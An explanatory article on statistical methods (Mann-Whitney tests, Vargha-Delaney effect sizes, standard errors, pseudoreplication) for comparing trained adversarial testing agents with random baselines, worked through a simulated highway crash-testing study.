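# Statistical comparison of learned and random agents in safety testing

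## What a comparison between a trained tester and a random one has to show

Automated safety testing searches for situations in which a machine fails, such as a self-driving car hitting another vehicle, an aircraft controller letting two planes come too close, or a language model giving instructions it should refuse to give. Engineers cannot list all such situations by hand, so researchers increasingly train a second system, the testing agent, to find them. The agent often learns by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error in which a program receives a numerical reward for outcomes its designers want, in this case failures of the system under test. To show that the training was worthwhile, researchers compare the agent with a random baseline, a tester that picks its actions or inputs by chance. Both testers' results vary from run to run, so comparing them requires statistics.

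In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella set up such a comparison on a simulated two-lane highway. The car behind is the system under test, and it has already learned to drive fast and avoid collisions. The car in front is the testing agent, which earns reward partly for driving well and partly for closing in on the rear car and causing a crash. Once a second, it chooses one of five actions: move to the left lane, move to the right lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. Each encounter, or episode, counts as a failure if the cars collide and ends without a failure if the rear car overtakes or 30 seconds pass.

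The random baseline was a front car that chose among the same five actions with equal probability, tested under the same conditions and for the same number of episodes. The researchers trained the testing agent ten times and measured each resulting agent in ten test runs of 2,000 episodes. The failure rate, the share of episodes in which the rear car crashed, averaged 95 percent for the trained cars and 39 percent for the random car.

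### Why random is the minimum

The random front car made the rear car crash in 39 percent of encounters, perhaps partly because the two cars start only 0.5 to 2 meters apart. This result matters as much as the trained car's 95 percent, because readers who saw only the trained car's result would have attributed all of it to training.

Any tester looks good against a system that fails easily, and a random baseline measures how easily it fails. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (2019) measures an experiment's difficulty by the share of starting positions from which a random opponent succeeds. In one case, a random opponent found violations about 10 percent of the time, while the trained opponent caught the system under test from 68 percent of the starting positions, a gain of about 58 points. The highway car had a higher success rate, 95 percent, but a slightly smaller gain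 over its random baseline, 56 points.

Random inputs can also account for a good part of a bug count. SafePlanner is a tool that tests the planning software of automated cars. *SafePlanner* (2026) reports that a version without the guided scenario generation and scoring, run on random inputs, still found four bugs, or 40 percent of the full tool's total.

Without a random baseline, an easy problem can look hard. In 2009 Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues published "Automatically finding patches using genetic programming," which won an ACM SIGSOFT distinguished paper award and the IFIP Manfred Paul Award. Genetic programming starts with randomly altered copies of a faulty program, favors those that pass the most tests, and alters and recombines them over several generations. The researchers ran their method 100 times on each program but did not compare it with random search.

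*A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) reexamined the published figures. Each run evolved 40 candidates over ten generations, for a total of 400 evaluations, whereas research on test generation often allows 100,000 for a single branch of a program. For half of the programs, the average run needed at most 41 evaluations. Arcuri and Briand concluded that, on average, a working patch appeared in the random first population, before the evolutionary search began. They attributed this to search operators tailored to a small set of bugs. But their inference is indirect, because the repair tool skipped candidates identical to ones it had already scored and took six generations on average to find a patch. Evolution may therefore have helped even when the evaluation count was low.

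A head-to-head comparison is better evidence, and Qi, Mao and colleagues ran one in 2014. Their random-search tool outperformed GenProg, an evolutionary repair tool, on 23 of 24 real bugs, with fewer attempted patches and fewer test executions. *ARJA* (2017) reported the opposite for a different repair method. Averaged over 30 runs, genetic search clearly beat random search, particularly on bugs that needed changes in several places. Almost all the patches in the 2014 comparison amounted to deleting one piece of functionality, which is the kind of change random search can find without guidance.

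A random agent is still an easy baseline to beat. On the highway, the trained car tended to slow down, and the crash came after about three seconds. A front car that always brakes would have been a natural second baseline. It might have come close to the trained car's 95 percent, and the comparison with the random car's 39 percent doesn't rule this out.

### Three sources of chance

If a trained tester scores higher than a random one, the difference could be due to luck in the episodes drawn, the test run or the training run. In a simulation, all of this luck comes from random number generators, each started by a number called a seed. The same seed always yields the same sequence of chance events, while a different seed yields a different sequence. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) repeated six training runs with their original seeds and got bit-for-bit identical agents.

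That study trained two kinds of agent, one with memory and one without, to find a red ball in small grid worlds, using 30 seeds for each kind. It was not looking for safety failures, but its design separates the sources of random variation unusually well. Some episodes are harder than others for every agent, and the map (the layout of walls and objects) accounted for more of the variation in final success than any other single component. A tester that happens to draw easy situations therefore gets a score that overstates its skill. A fair comparison gives both testers the same situations, or gives each a great many.

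Testing the same agent again in the same situations also changes the score, because the agent's choices, the simulator or the physical surroundings vary a little. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, ran trained models on a real robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket from ten fixed placements. Two tests of the same model differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average.

Agents trained with the same code and settings can differ considerably in skill if their seeds differ. Final success among Reveron-Fonseca's 30 memory agents had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points, and the randomness of evaluation explained only 16 percent of the variance between them. Most of the rest came from real differences between the trained agents. For the agents without memory, evaluation explained 37 percent. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource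 Language* (2026), where only the training seed changed, the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance.

Running more episodes gives a more precise failure rate for one trained agent but doesn't show how the agent from the next training run would perform. A researcher who tests a single trained car for 20,000 episodes has 20,000 observations of that car but only one of the training method. For a claim about a training method, the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one independent observation, is the training run, and Reveron-Fonseca counted that way. The random baseline involves no training, so its results vary only with the episodes and the test run.

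### Testing for a difference

The standard error of the mean (SEM) indicates how far an average would typically move if someone repeated the whole experiment. It equals the standard deviation of independent values divided by the square root of their number. For the 30 memory agents, it is 8.7/√30, or about 1.6 percentage points. Halving it would take 120 training runs instead of 30.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis that there is no difference, for instance that the trained and random testers have the same average failure rate. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) defines the p-value as the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose four training runs all score higher than four runs of the random baseline. If the labels "trained"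 and "random" meant nothing, all 70 ways of splitting the eight results into two labeled groups of four would be equally likely. In two of them, every result in one group is higher than every result in the other, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. Readers often mistake the p-value for the probability that the two testers are equally good.

Researchers usually claim a difference when the p-value is below 0.05. At this threshold, about 1 in 20 comparisons between equally good testers produces a type I error, a claimed difference that does not exist. A type II error is a failure to detect a real difference. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, and researchers commonly aim for 0.8, which means missing one in five. Small studies often have much less power, so a high p-value from three or four runs is poor evidence that a trained tester is no better than a random one.

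An effect size measures how large the difference is, which none of these quantities does. On the highway, the plain effect size is 95 minus 39, or 56 percentage points. A standardized effect size puts the difference on a common scale. One way is to divide the difference by the standard deviation. Another is the Vargha-Delaney effect size, which estimates how often a randomly chosen result from one group exceeds a randomly chosen result from the other.

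Simulated episodes are easy to run in large numbers, so even a very small difference between testers can become statistically significant. Suppose a trained tester causes a failure in 51 percent of episodes and a random one in 50 percent. After 2,000 episodes each, the p-value is around 0.5. After 100,000 each, it is below 0.0001, although the trained tester is still only one percentage point better. Arcuri and Briand argue that experimenters with randomized algorithms can nearly always get a p-value below 0.05, and that they should pay more attention to whether the advantage matters in practice.

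Averages can mislead too. Arcuri and Briand give the example of three runs of random testing that find their first failure after 24, 2 and 274 tests. The mean is 100, which is far from all three results. Skewed results like these are one reason researchers often use the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the results instead of their averages.

### What researchers did, and two pieces of advice

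For their longer guide, *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms* (2014), Arcuri and Briand reviewed software engineering papers from 2009 and 2010. They found 54 that used randomized algorithms, whose results depend on chance. Of these, 27 reported at least 10 runs, 19 used a statistical test, and one reported a standardized effect size. Readers of the 35 papers without a test had no formal check on whether the better method had only been lucky. The figures are old and cover software engineering broadly, not current safety testing.

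Arcuri and Briand recommend two-sided tests, which account for differences in either direction. A one-sided test checks only whether the trained tester is better, and can reduce a p-value from 0.08 to 0.04. To justify using one, a researcher would have to rule out beforehand that training makes a tester worse. That is hard to defend, because an agent can settle into a useless habit during training, and in the program-repair comparison random search did better on 23 of 24 bugs.

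Arcuri and Briand also warn against adding runs until the result becomes significant, since each check of the data is another chance for a false positive. Suppose two testers are equally good and a researcher checks after each of five equal batches of runs, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05. The researcher will claim a difference about 14 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. Choosing the number of runs in advance avoids this problem. A p-value of 0.06 at the end of the planned runs is then a legitimate result, and it doesn't prevent anyone from choosing a tester. If the two require similar resources, Arcuri and Briand would choose the one that performed better.

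### Four questions for every comparison

Both testers need the same situations, available actions, definition of failure and test budget, which is the number of episodes, attempts or hours each may use. Unequal conditions can create an apparent advantage. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a replication in which a published learned tester and a random one became statistically indistinguishable under the same conditions. Training also adds to the episodes a learned tester uses. Each trained highway car had up to 2,000 practice episodes before its test began, while the random car needed none.

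A paper may count an episode, a test run or a training run as one observation, and this choice determines what the p-value applies to. Ten thousand episodes in which one trained agent repeats the same strategy can produce a tiny p-value for that agent while barely testing the training method.

To judge how large the difference is, readers need the raw failure rates of both testers alongside any standardized effect size. If repeated runs hardly vary, the Vargha-Delaney measure can reach its maximum even when the failure rates differ by only one percentage point.

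The comparison has to show how far its result generalizes. Doreste and colleagues used one simulator and one rear car, and a tester can learn the quirks of the one system it trains against. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that with 64 test maps, no number of training runs could estimate the memory-free agents' success on unseen maps to within 5 points, and only more maps would help. It also matters whether the failures would count against the system outside the test. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that most methods for generating critical driving tests ignore what the tested car can physically do, and so create situations no driver could handle, such as a vehicle that suddenly cuts across the road. Doreste and colleagues prevented one such situation by ending the episode when the rear car overtakes, because the trained car might otherwise have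 learned to ram it from behind. Without such precautions, a tester can beat the random baseline by a wide margin and still not find a fault that an engineer could fix.

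## A trained highway adversary: the Mann-Whitney test and the Vargha-Delaney effect size

Doreste and colleagues ran their highway comparison in HighwayEnv, an open-source simulator popular in reinforcement learning research. Each car receives the position and velocity of both cars along and across the road, eight numbers in all. It learns with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each of its five actions will bring.

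The researchers trained the rear car first, behind a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to the traffic and changes lanes when that lets it go faster. The rear car earned reward for speed (weight 0.4) and for keeping to the right lane (weight 0.1), and lost reward for crashing (weight −1). The researchers trained ten rear cars this way and chose the one that crashed least to be the system under test. Its failure rate behind the rule-based driver was 0.00 to two decimals.

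### A reward for driving well and causing a crash

Each front car began as a copy of the rear car, so it could already drive and only had to learn to cause crashes. The first part of its reward was the rear car's own reward without the crash penalty. The second part depended on how the two cars were moving relative to each other in that second:

- If the front car was pulling away, it lost the difference in speed plus 0.01. Driving 3 m/s faster than the rear car therefore cost it 3.01.
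- If the cars were moving sideways relative to each other, it lost a third of the difference in sideways speed.
- If the cars were getting closer, it earned 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between them in meters. That is 0.1 at 9 meters and 0.5 at 1 meter.

The sideways penalty discouraged lane changes, because a rear car in the other lane can overtake and end the episode. The researchers kept it mild because a front car that starts in the wrong lane must change lanes to cause a crash. A crash also earned a bonus of about a tenth of the reward collected during the episode. The researchers avoided a large fixed bonus because rare, large rewards can disrupt training.

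The driving part of the reward was meant to discourage crashes that no driver could avoid, since these would reveal no weakness in the rear car. The researchers did not directly measure how many crashes were avoidable, but their second experiment gives some evidence. They took the front car with the highest failure rate and retrained the rear car behind it ten times. None of the retrained cars crashed in the tests. The retrained cars had learned to drop to the minimum speed and stay there, so a cautious enough driver could avoid a crash with this front car, at least once the front car had stopped learning.

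For the main comparison, the researchers matched the ten test runs of each trained front car with ten new test runs of the random car, for a total of 200 test runs and 400,000 episodes. In tests, a trained car always takes the action it rates highest, so its results vary mainly with the starting positions, lanes and speeds. On a two-lane road, one of the random car's two lane changes is always impossible and has no effect, so in a typical second the car has a 20 percent chance of changing lanes, 20 percent of speeding up, 20 percent of slowing down and 40 percent of carrying on.

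The trained cars' average failure rates ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, and four of the ten made the rear car crash in almost every episode. The random car's averages ranged from 0.38 to 0.41. For each of the ten pairings, the researchers reported a Mann-Whitney p-value of 10⁻⁵ and a Vargha-Delaney effect size of 1.00. Ten comparisons rarely give identical statistics, and a smaller example helps explain why these did.

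### The test on ten numbers

Suppose a researcher trains five testing agents and tests each agent once over 100 episodes. The agents cause 12, 15, 15, 19 and 24 failures. Five test runs of the random baseline produce 9, 11, 12, 14 and 15. The averages are 17 and 12.2, but the two groups overlap.

The Mann-Whitney test compares every trained result with every random one, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the trained result is higher, 0.5 if the two are equal and 0 if the random result is higher.

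| Trained result | Random results below it | Ties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 19 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 24 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 21.5 |

The total, 21.5, is the test statistic U. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the Vargha-Delaney effect size:

Â12 = U/(n₁n₂) = 21.5/25 = 0.86

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of results in groups 1 and 2. The hat on the A marks a sample estimate, and the subscript means group 1 compared with group 2. If we pick one result at random from each group, the trained agent's result will be higher than the random agent's 86 percent of the time, counting each tie as half.

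Counting pairs becomes tedious with larger samples, so software usually works from ranks. It sorts all ten results from lowest to highest and numbers them from 1 to 10. Equal results share the average of their positions. The two 12s occupy positions 3 and 4, so each gets rank 3.5, and the three 15s occupy positions 6, 7 and 8, so each gets rank 7. The trained results then have ranks 3.5, 7, 7, 9 and 10, and their rank sum R₁ is 36.5. U follows by subtraction:

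U = R₁ − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 = 36.5 − 15 = 21.5

The 15 is the lowest possible rank sum for five results (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), so U measures how far the trained group's rank sum is above that minimum. The same calculation for the random group gives 3.5, and the two U values always add up to the number of pairs.

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the results, so an extreme result has limited influence. If the best trained agent had caused 90 failures instead of 24, the trained average would rise from 17 to 30.2, but U would still be 21.5.

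### From U to a p-value

If the trained and random testers were the same, each would win about half the pairs. The expected value of U is then n₁n₂/2, or 12.5 here, and the observed 21.5 is 9 above it. The exact p-value comes from relabeling the results, as in the earlier example of four runs against four. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten results "trained," and in 20 of them U is at least 9 away from 12.5 in either direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 20/252, or 0.079.

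With larger groups the number of labelings grows very quickly, and software often uses an approximation instead. When the labels mean nothing, U roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with this variance:

n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12

For the example that is 22.9. Ties reduce it slightly. With N = n₁ + n₂, and t for the number of results sharing a value, the corrected variance is:

(n₁n₂/12) × [N + 1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(N(N − 1))]

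The pair of 12s contributes 6 to the sum and the three 15s contribute 24, which reduces the variance to 22.2 and the standard deviation to 4.71. The observed U is 9/4.71, or 1.91, standard deviations above its expected value, which gives a p-value of 0.056. The exact p-value of 0.079 is more trustworthy, because a smooth curve only roughly approximates the distribution of U over the 252 possible labelings.

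The p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05 by either method, but an Â12 of 0.86 is conventionally considered a large effect. Both can be true because five runs per group are too few to tell whether the trained agents really win most pairs or were lucky this time. Reporting both the p-value and the effect size shows that the result is promising but rests on little data.

When the outcome is the time or number of attempts before the first failure, lower values are better for the tester, and a good testing agent has an Â12 below 0.5. Readers therefore need to check which group comes first and what the values measure.

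### What a significant result means

The null hypothesis of the Mann-Whitney test is that both groups come from the same distribution, so every possible result is as likely for one tester as for the other. This is stricter than having the same average. The test is good at detecting when one tester tends to produce higher results than the other. If two testers differ only in how much their results vary, the test may miss the difference entirely, and its false positive rate can differ from 5 percent.

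The Mann-Whitney test can give a significant result even when the medians are equal, although researchers often describe it as a comparison of medians. Suppose a trained and a random tester each have 21 test runs, with a median of 20 failures. Ten of the trained runs have between 15 and 19 failures and ten have more than 25. Ten of the random runs have fewer than 15 and ten have between 21 and 25. If each trained run is paired with each random run, the trained run has more failures in 73 percent of the pairs, and the p-value is about 0.01. As Arcuri and Briand note, a significant result shows a difference in medians only if the two distributions have the same shape.

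Unlike the t-test, its most common alternative, the Mann-Whitney test doesn't compare averages. Arcuri and Briand point out that the two tests can favor opposite testers. If each random input has a 1 percent chance of triggering a failure, random testing needs 100 inputs on average, but half the time it succeeds within 69, because a few very long searches pull the average up. A guided tester that always needs 85 has the better average, yet random testing finds its failure first about 57 percent of the time. With enough runs, a t-test would favor the guided tester and a Mann-Whitney test the random one.

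The more useful answer depends on the decision. A company that pays for every simulated test over hundreds of searches should care about the average and would choose the guided tester. Someone who wants the method more likely to find a failure first in a single search should choose random testing. Arcuri and Briand recommend the Mann-Whitney test for most comparisons of randomized algorithms.

### Why every highway p-value is the same

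In each highway pairing, all ten test runs of the trained car had higher failure rates than all ten of the random car. The trained car therefore had the higher rate in all 100 run-to-run comparisons, so U was 100 and Â12 was 1.00. There are 184,756 ways to label ten of twenty results "trained," and only two separate the groups completely, one with the trained car higher and one with the random car higher. The exact p-value is therefore 2/184,756, or 1.08 × 10⁻⁵, which matches the reported 10⁻⁵. The normal approximation without a correction for ties gives about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the reported value probably came from the exact method.

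With ten runs per agent, the reported p-value is the smallest that the exact Mann-Whitney test can produce. It would have been the same if the trained car had beaten the random one by only two percentage points in every pair of runs.

| Results per group | Ways to label them | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000011 |
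| 20 | about 138 billion | 0.000000000015 |

With three runs per group, a Mann-Whitney test cannot reach 0.05 even with a perfect result, so a researcher who plans only three training runs has ruled out a significant result before starting. At the other end of the table, a p-value of 10⁻¹¹ from twenty runs per group does not indicate a better tester than a p-value of 10⁻⁵ from ten, because the difference comes only from the number of runs.

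A t-test has no such lower limit on its p-value. On the highway data, where the gap is 56 points and the standard errors are a fraction of a percentage point, it would give an extremely small one. That value would depend on the far tails of a normal distribution, and ten results are too few to confirm that the data follow one that far out. The smaller p-value also wouldn't make the conclusion more useful.

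Each reported p-value applies to a single trained car, because it compares ten test runs of that car with ten of the random car. The published averages, one per training run, also allow a test of the training method. The lowest of the ten trained averages is 0.90 and the highest of the ten random averages is 0.41, so the groups again do not overlap and the p-value is again 2/184,756.

This second result supports the method, but only against one rear car. All ten front cars also started as copies of that car, so the result doesn't show how training would go from a different starting point.

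### Where the effect size comes from

Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong proposed the idea behind Â12 in 1992, under the name "common language effect size." They wanted a measure that people without statistical training could understand, and illustrated it with the heights of young American adults. *CL*, a short explanatory note, gives the men's average as 69.7 inches (standard deviation 2.8) and the women's as 64.3 inches (standard deviation 2.6).

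If both distributions are normal, the height difference between a random man and a random woman is also normal. Its average is 5.4 inches and its standard deviation is √(2.8² + 2.6²), or 3.8 inches. Zero lies 1.41 standard deviations below the average, so the man is taller in 92 percent of pairs. Cohen's d, the older measure of this gap, is hard for most people to interpret. It is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, which is 2.00 here.

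McGraw and Wong's calculation relied on the normal distribution, which suits heights better than crash counts. *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics* (Vargha and Delaney, 2000) introduced a replacement, called A, that works for any results that can be put in order, including whole numbers with many ties. *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator* (Ruscio and Gera, 2013) connects the label A with the area under a curve used to judge diagnostic tests. Ruscio and Gera calculate A by counting pairs, with half a point for a tie, as in the example above.

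Some papers report Cliff's delta instead. It is the share of pairs the first group wins minus the share it loses. In the small example, the trained agents won 20 pairs and lost 2, so delta is 18/25, or 0.72. It carries the same information as Â12 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the conversion is simple:

delta = 2 × Â12 − 1

A third measure, r, is the standardized value of U divided by the square root of the total number of results. Fiel Peres, in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, describes it as the one researchers report most often after a Mann-Whitney test. It is harder to interpret because r would be 0.85 for the completely separated highway results, and a reader who expects complete separation to give 1 could think the results overlap.

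### What counts as large

Fiel Peres lists the thresholds that Vargha and Delaney suggested for Â12 as 0.56 for a small effect, 0.64 for a medium one and 0.71 for a large one. These are translations of the cut-offs for d that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1988, which are 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. The software manual page *Interpret Standardized Differences* still uses Cohen's cut-offs as its default.

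The translation works like the height example. If both groups are normal with the same standard deviation, the difference between a random result from each has a standard deviation √2 times that of either group. The first group's result then wins with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value falls less than x standard deviations above its average.

| Label | Cohen's d | d/√2 | Â12 | Cliff's delta |
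|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.556 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.638 | 0.28 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.714 | 0.43 |

The thresholds for delta come from the same calculation as those for Â12. Rounding makes the two sets look slightly inconsistent, since 2 × 0.56 − 1 is 0.12 and the delta threshold is 0.11. Fiel Peres notes that other statisticians prefer 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for delta, so a value of 0.45 can be medium in one paper and large in another.

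Cohen's labels came from the behavioral sciences, where people vary widely and a shift of 0.8 standard deviations is hard to achieve. Fiel Peres warns that the labels are rules of thumb and may not match practical importance. For example, a difference in blood sugar can count as large but be too small to matter to a doctor.

The mismatch can be much worse in simulation. If a tester causes a failure in 39 percent of episodes, the failure rate measured over a 2,000-episode run has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. By the usual convention, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is "large", and here that is only about 0.9 points. Raising the failure rate from 39 to 39.9 percent would therefore count as a large effect, although hardly any engineer would consider the improvement worthwhile.

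### When the effect size stops growing

Once the two groups no longer overlap, Â12 stays at its maximum of 1.00 however far apart they are. In the highway study, the trained cars averaged 95 percent and the random cars 39 percent, which gives an Â12 of 1.00. If the trained cars had averaged 42 percent and every one of their test runs had still beaten every random run, Â12 and the p-value would be the same.

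With 2,000 episodes per test run, a gap of 3 points would not always separate the groups, and the effect size Â12 would average about 0.97. With 20,000 episodes per run, chance would move each result by only about a third of a point, and the groups would almost certainly no longer overlap. Â12 would then rise to 1.00 even though the tester had not improved.

Â12 computed from averages over thousands of episodes differs from Â12 computed from single episodes. For single episodes, Â12 is the average score over all pairs of one episode with the trained car and one with the random car. A pair scores 1 if only the trained car caused a crash, 0.5 if both or neither did, and 0 if only the random car did. This average equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the failure rates (trained minus random).

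| Failure rates | Difference | Exact p-value, ten runs each | Â12 by test run | Â12 by episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.39 | 56 points | 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.42 and 0.39, no overlap between runs | 3 points | 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 | 0.515 |

The episode-based values distinguish a strong tester from a weak one, but they only restate the difference in failure rates, so it is easier to report the rates themselves. An Â12 is hard to interpret without its unit of analysis, because the same highway data give 1.00 or 0.78 depending on what the researcher counts.

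Confidence intervals don't solve the problem. Arcuri and Briand recommend giving one with every effect size to show how uncertain the estimate is. Ruscio and Gera recommend calculating it with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and records how much the effect size changes. When the groups don't overlap in the observed results, they don't overlap in any new sample either. The interval then runs from 1.00 to 1.00, which makes the estimate look certain even though it comes from only ten runs.

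### How hard was the highway problem?

Doreste and colleagues describe the trained car as significantly more effective than the random one, with a large effect size. Both statements are correct, but they would also be correct for the 3-point gap. The main evidence for the trained car is therefore the two failure rates, and how impressive they are depends on how easily the rear car crashes.

The rear car almost never crashed behind the rule-based driver, and the retrained cars never crashed behind the most dangerous trained driver, even though the reported starting gap of 0.5 to 2 meters suggests that the rear car crashes very easily. A rear car driving 2 m/s faster than the one in front would close even the widest gap in a second, and the cars choose an action only once a second.

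Those results are hard to reconcile with so short a gap. The simulator randomly draws lanes and starting speeds of 20 to 30 m/s. If all values are equally likely, about one episode in 16 starts with the rear car in the same lane as the front car and more than 5 m/s faster. With a gap of 1 meter and a front car that holds its speed, the rear car would have to brake at over 12 m/s² to avoid a crash, which is more than ordinary cars can manage. Retrained cars facing such starts should have crashed in a noticeable share of episodes. The actual gap may have been wider, for example if 0.5 to 2 was a spacing setting in the simulator rather than a distance in meters. Others can check this in the published code.

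With a wider gap, the random car's 39 percent crash rate would be better evidence about the rear car. The rear car had learned to drive behind a single, orderly driver, and a front car that changed speed and lane without reason was enough to make it crash that often. Much of its weakness probably came from a lack of practice with unfamiliar traffic, which a random front car can expose without any training. The trained front cars learned to exploit that weakness in nearly every episode.

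A rear car this fragile is also of little use for comparing trained testers with each other. The random baseline leaves 61 percentage points to gain, and the trained cars gained 56. Four of the ten already reached 100 percent, so a better training method would have had almost no room to improve the result. The retrained rear cars would be a harder target, but Doreste and colleagues tested them only behind the front car they had trained with. They did not report how often the retrained cars crash behind a random driver or behind a new front car trained to attack them.

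## The highway adversary again: standard errors within and between training runs

Doreste and colleagues tested each of their ten trained front cars repeatedly. The standard error of a car's average failure rate was 0.13 percentage points, averaged over the ten cars. Across the ten training runs, the standard error was 1.37 points, about ten times as large. The researchers therefore know the average result of the training method much less precisely than they know the failure rate of an individual car.

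### Test runs differ only in their episodes

Each episode either ends in a crash or doesn't, so chance affects the failure rate in the same way as it affects the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. The binomial standard error gives the size of this effect, where p is the failure rate and n the number of independent episodes:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the random car, p is 0.39 and n is 2,000, which gives a standard error of 1.09 percentage points for one test run. Averaging ten test runs divides this by √10, giving 0.345 points. The reported value is 0.35.

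The researchers calculated their standard error from the differences between the ten test runs, without using the binomial formula. If the simulator or the car had behaved differently from one test run to the next, the standard error would have been larger. Its match with the binomial value therefore suggests that only the episodes varied. A single test run of 20,000 episodes would have had the same standard error as ten runs of 2,000. Cowling makes a similar check on a robot arm, comparing the spread between repeated tests with the spread that independent draws would produce.

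The trained cars have a smaller standard error than the random car because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 100 percent. After ten test runs, the formula gives 0.19 points for a car with a 92 percent failure rate and zero for a car with a 100 percent failure rate. The average over the ten trained cars should be about 0.12 points, close to the reported 0.13. So the smaller standard error doesn't mean that training made the cars more consistent.

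The random car's results vary more between batches than expected. The researchers tested it in ten batches of ten test runs. If only the episodes differed, the ten batch averages would have a standard error of about 0.11 points, but the reported figure is 0.17. Chance alone would produce such an excess about once in a hundred studies, so something else may have changed slightly between batches. The extra variation is about 0.4 points per batch, which hardly matters beside a 56-point advantage.

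### Training runs differ far more

The ten trained cars had average failure rates of 92, 90, 100, 92, 100, 100, 90, 93, 93 and 100 percent, with a mean of 95 percent. The squared distances from the mean add up to 176, and dividing by nine gives a variance of 19.6 and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 gives a standard error of 1.40. The published standard error of 1.37, which implies a standard deviation of 4.3, differs slightly because the published rates are rounded.

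Six of the ten cars had failure rates between 90 and 93 percent, and the other four were at 100, so none was near the mean of about 95. Training seems to have typically led to one of two outcomes, perhaps because some cars never learned to handle a certain kind of starting position. The published data can't confirm this, but a plot of the ten values would have shown the gap, which a mean and standard error don't show.

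The cars' averages vary partly because of the test episodes and partly because of training. These two sources are independent, so their variances add. The published standard error implies a total variance of 18.8. The test episodes contribute 0.026, which is the average squared standard error of the individual cars. Training therefore accounts for more than 99.8 percent of the variance.

This split shows what additional testing could have achieved. If k is the number of training runs and m the number of test runs per car, then:

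standard error = √((V_train + V_test/m)/k)

On the highway, V_train is about 18.7, and V_test, the variance of a single 2,000-episode test run, is about 0.26.

| Training runs | Test runs per car | Standard error of the method's average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.69 |

Nine of the ten test runs per car thus added almost no information about training. The researchers used 20,000 episodes to train the front cars and 200,000 to test them. With the same total, they could have trained 100 cars and tested each for 200 episodes. The standard error would then have been about 0.46 points, a third of the published value. Training episodes take more computing than test episodes, so the reduction would be smaller for the same amount of computing.

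The best split between training runs and tests per run depends on the learning method and the measure. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid worlds, testing each agent three times instead of once reduced the number of training runs needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36. But when the outcome was a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, evaluation noise made up 76 percent of the variance, and testing three times instead of once halved the number of training runs needed. In Cowling's robot study, one model trained with Diffusion Policy reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes, and another trained the same way reached it in 2 of 20. For another method, π0.5, the study found no detectable difference between seeds. A short pilot study with a few training runs and repeated tests can show whether more of the variation comes from training or from testing.

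### What counts as one observation

The ecologist Hurlbert called the mistake of treating dependent observations as independent pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, illustrates it with two rats drawn from a population whose true average on some test is 50. A researcher measures each rat ten times to test whether the population average differs from 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true value. Using one average per rat gives a p-value of 0.287 and an interval from −46 to 119. The researcher could describe these two rats better by measuring them more times, but would need more rats to get new information about the population.

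The mistake is common even in fields that teach students to avoid it. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal experiments in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. Pseudoreplication occurred in 46 percent of the studies, and only 22 percent had repeated the experiment on the correct unit.

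In the highway study, the trained cars correspond to the rats and the test runs to the measurements. The intraclass correlation, which is the variance between units divided by the total variance, measures how similar the observations within one unit are. It was 0.83 for the rats and is 0.99 for the trained cars' test runs, so a second test run of the same car adds almost no information about the training method. Treating all 100 test runs of trained cars as independent would give a standard error of 0.42 points instead of 1.37, and treating the 200,000 episodes as independent would reduce it to 0.05.

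Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends summarizing each independent run of a computing experiment in one number and calculating all statistics from those numbers. In the highway experiment, that means one failure rate per trained car. The same precaution applies to language models when testers try each prompt several times.

Doreste and colleagues' published tests count test runs instead, so each p-value applies to a single trained car and not to the training method.

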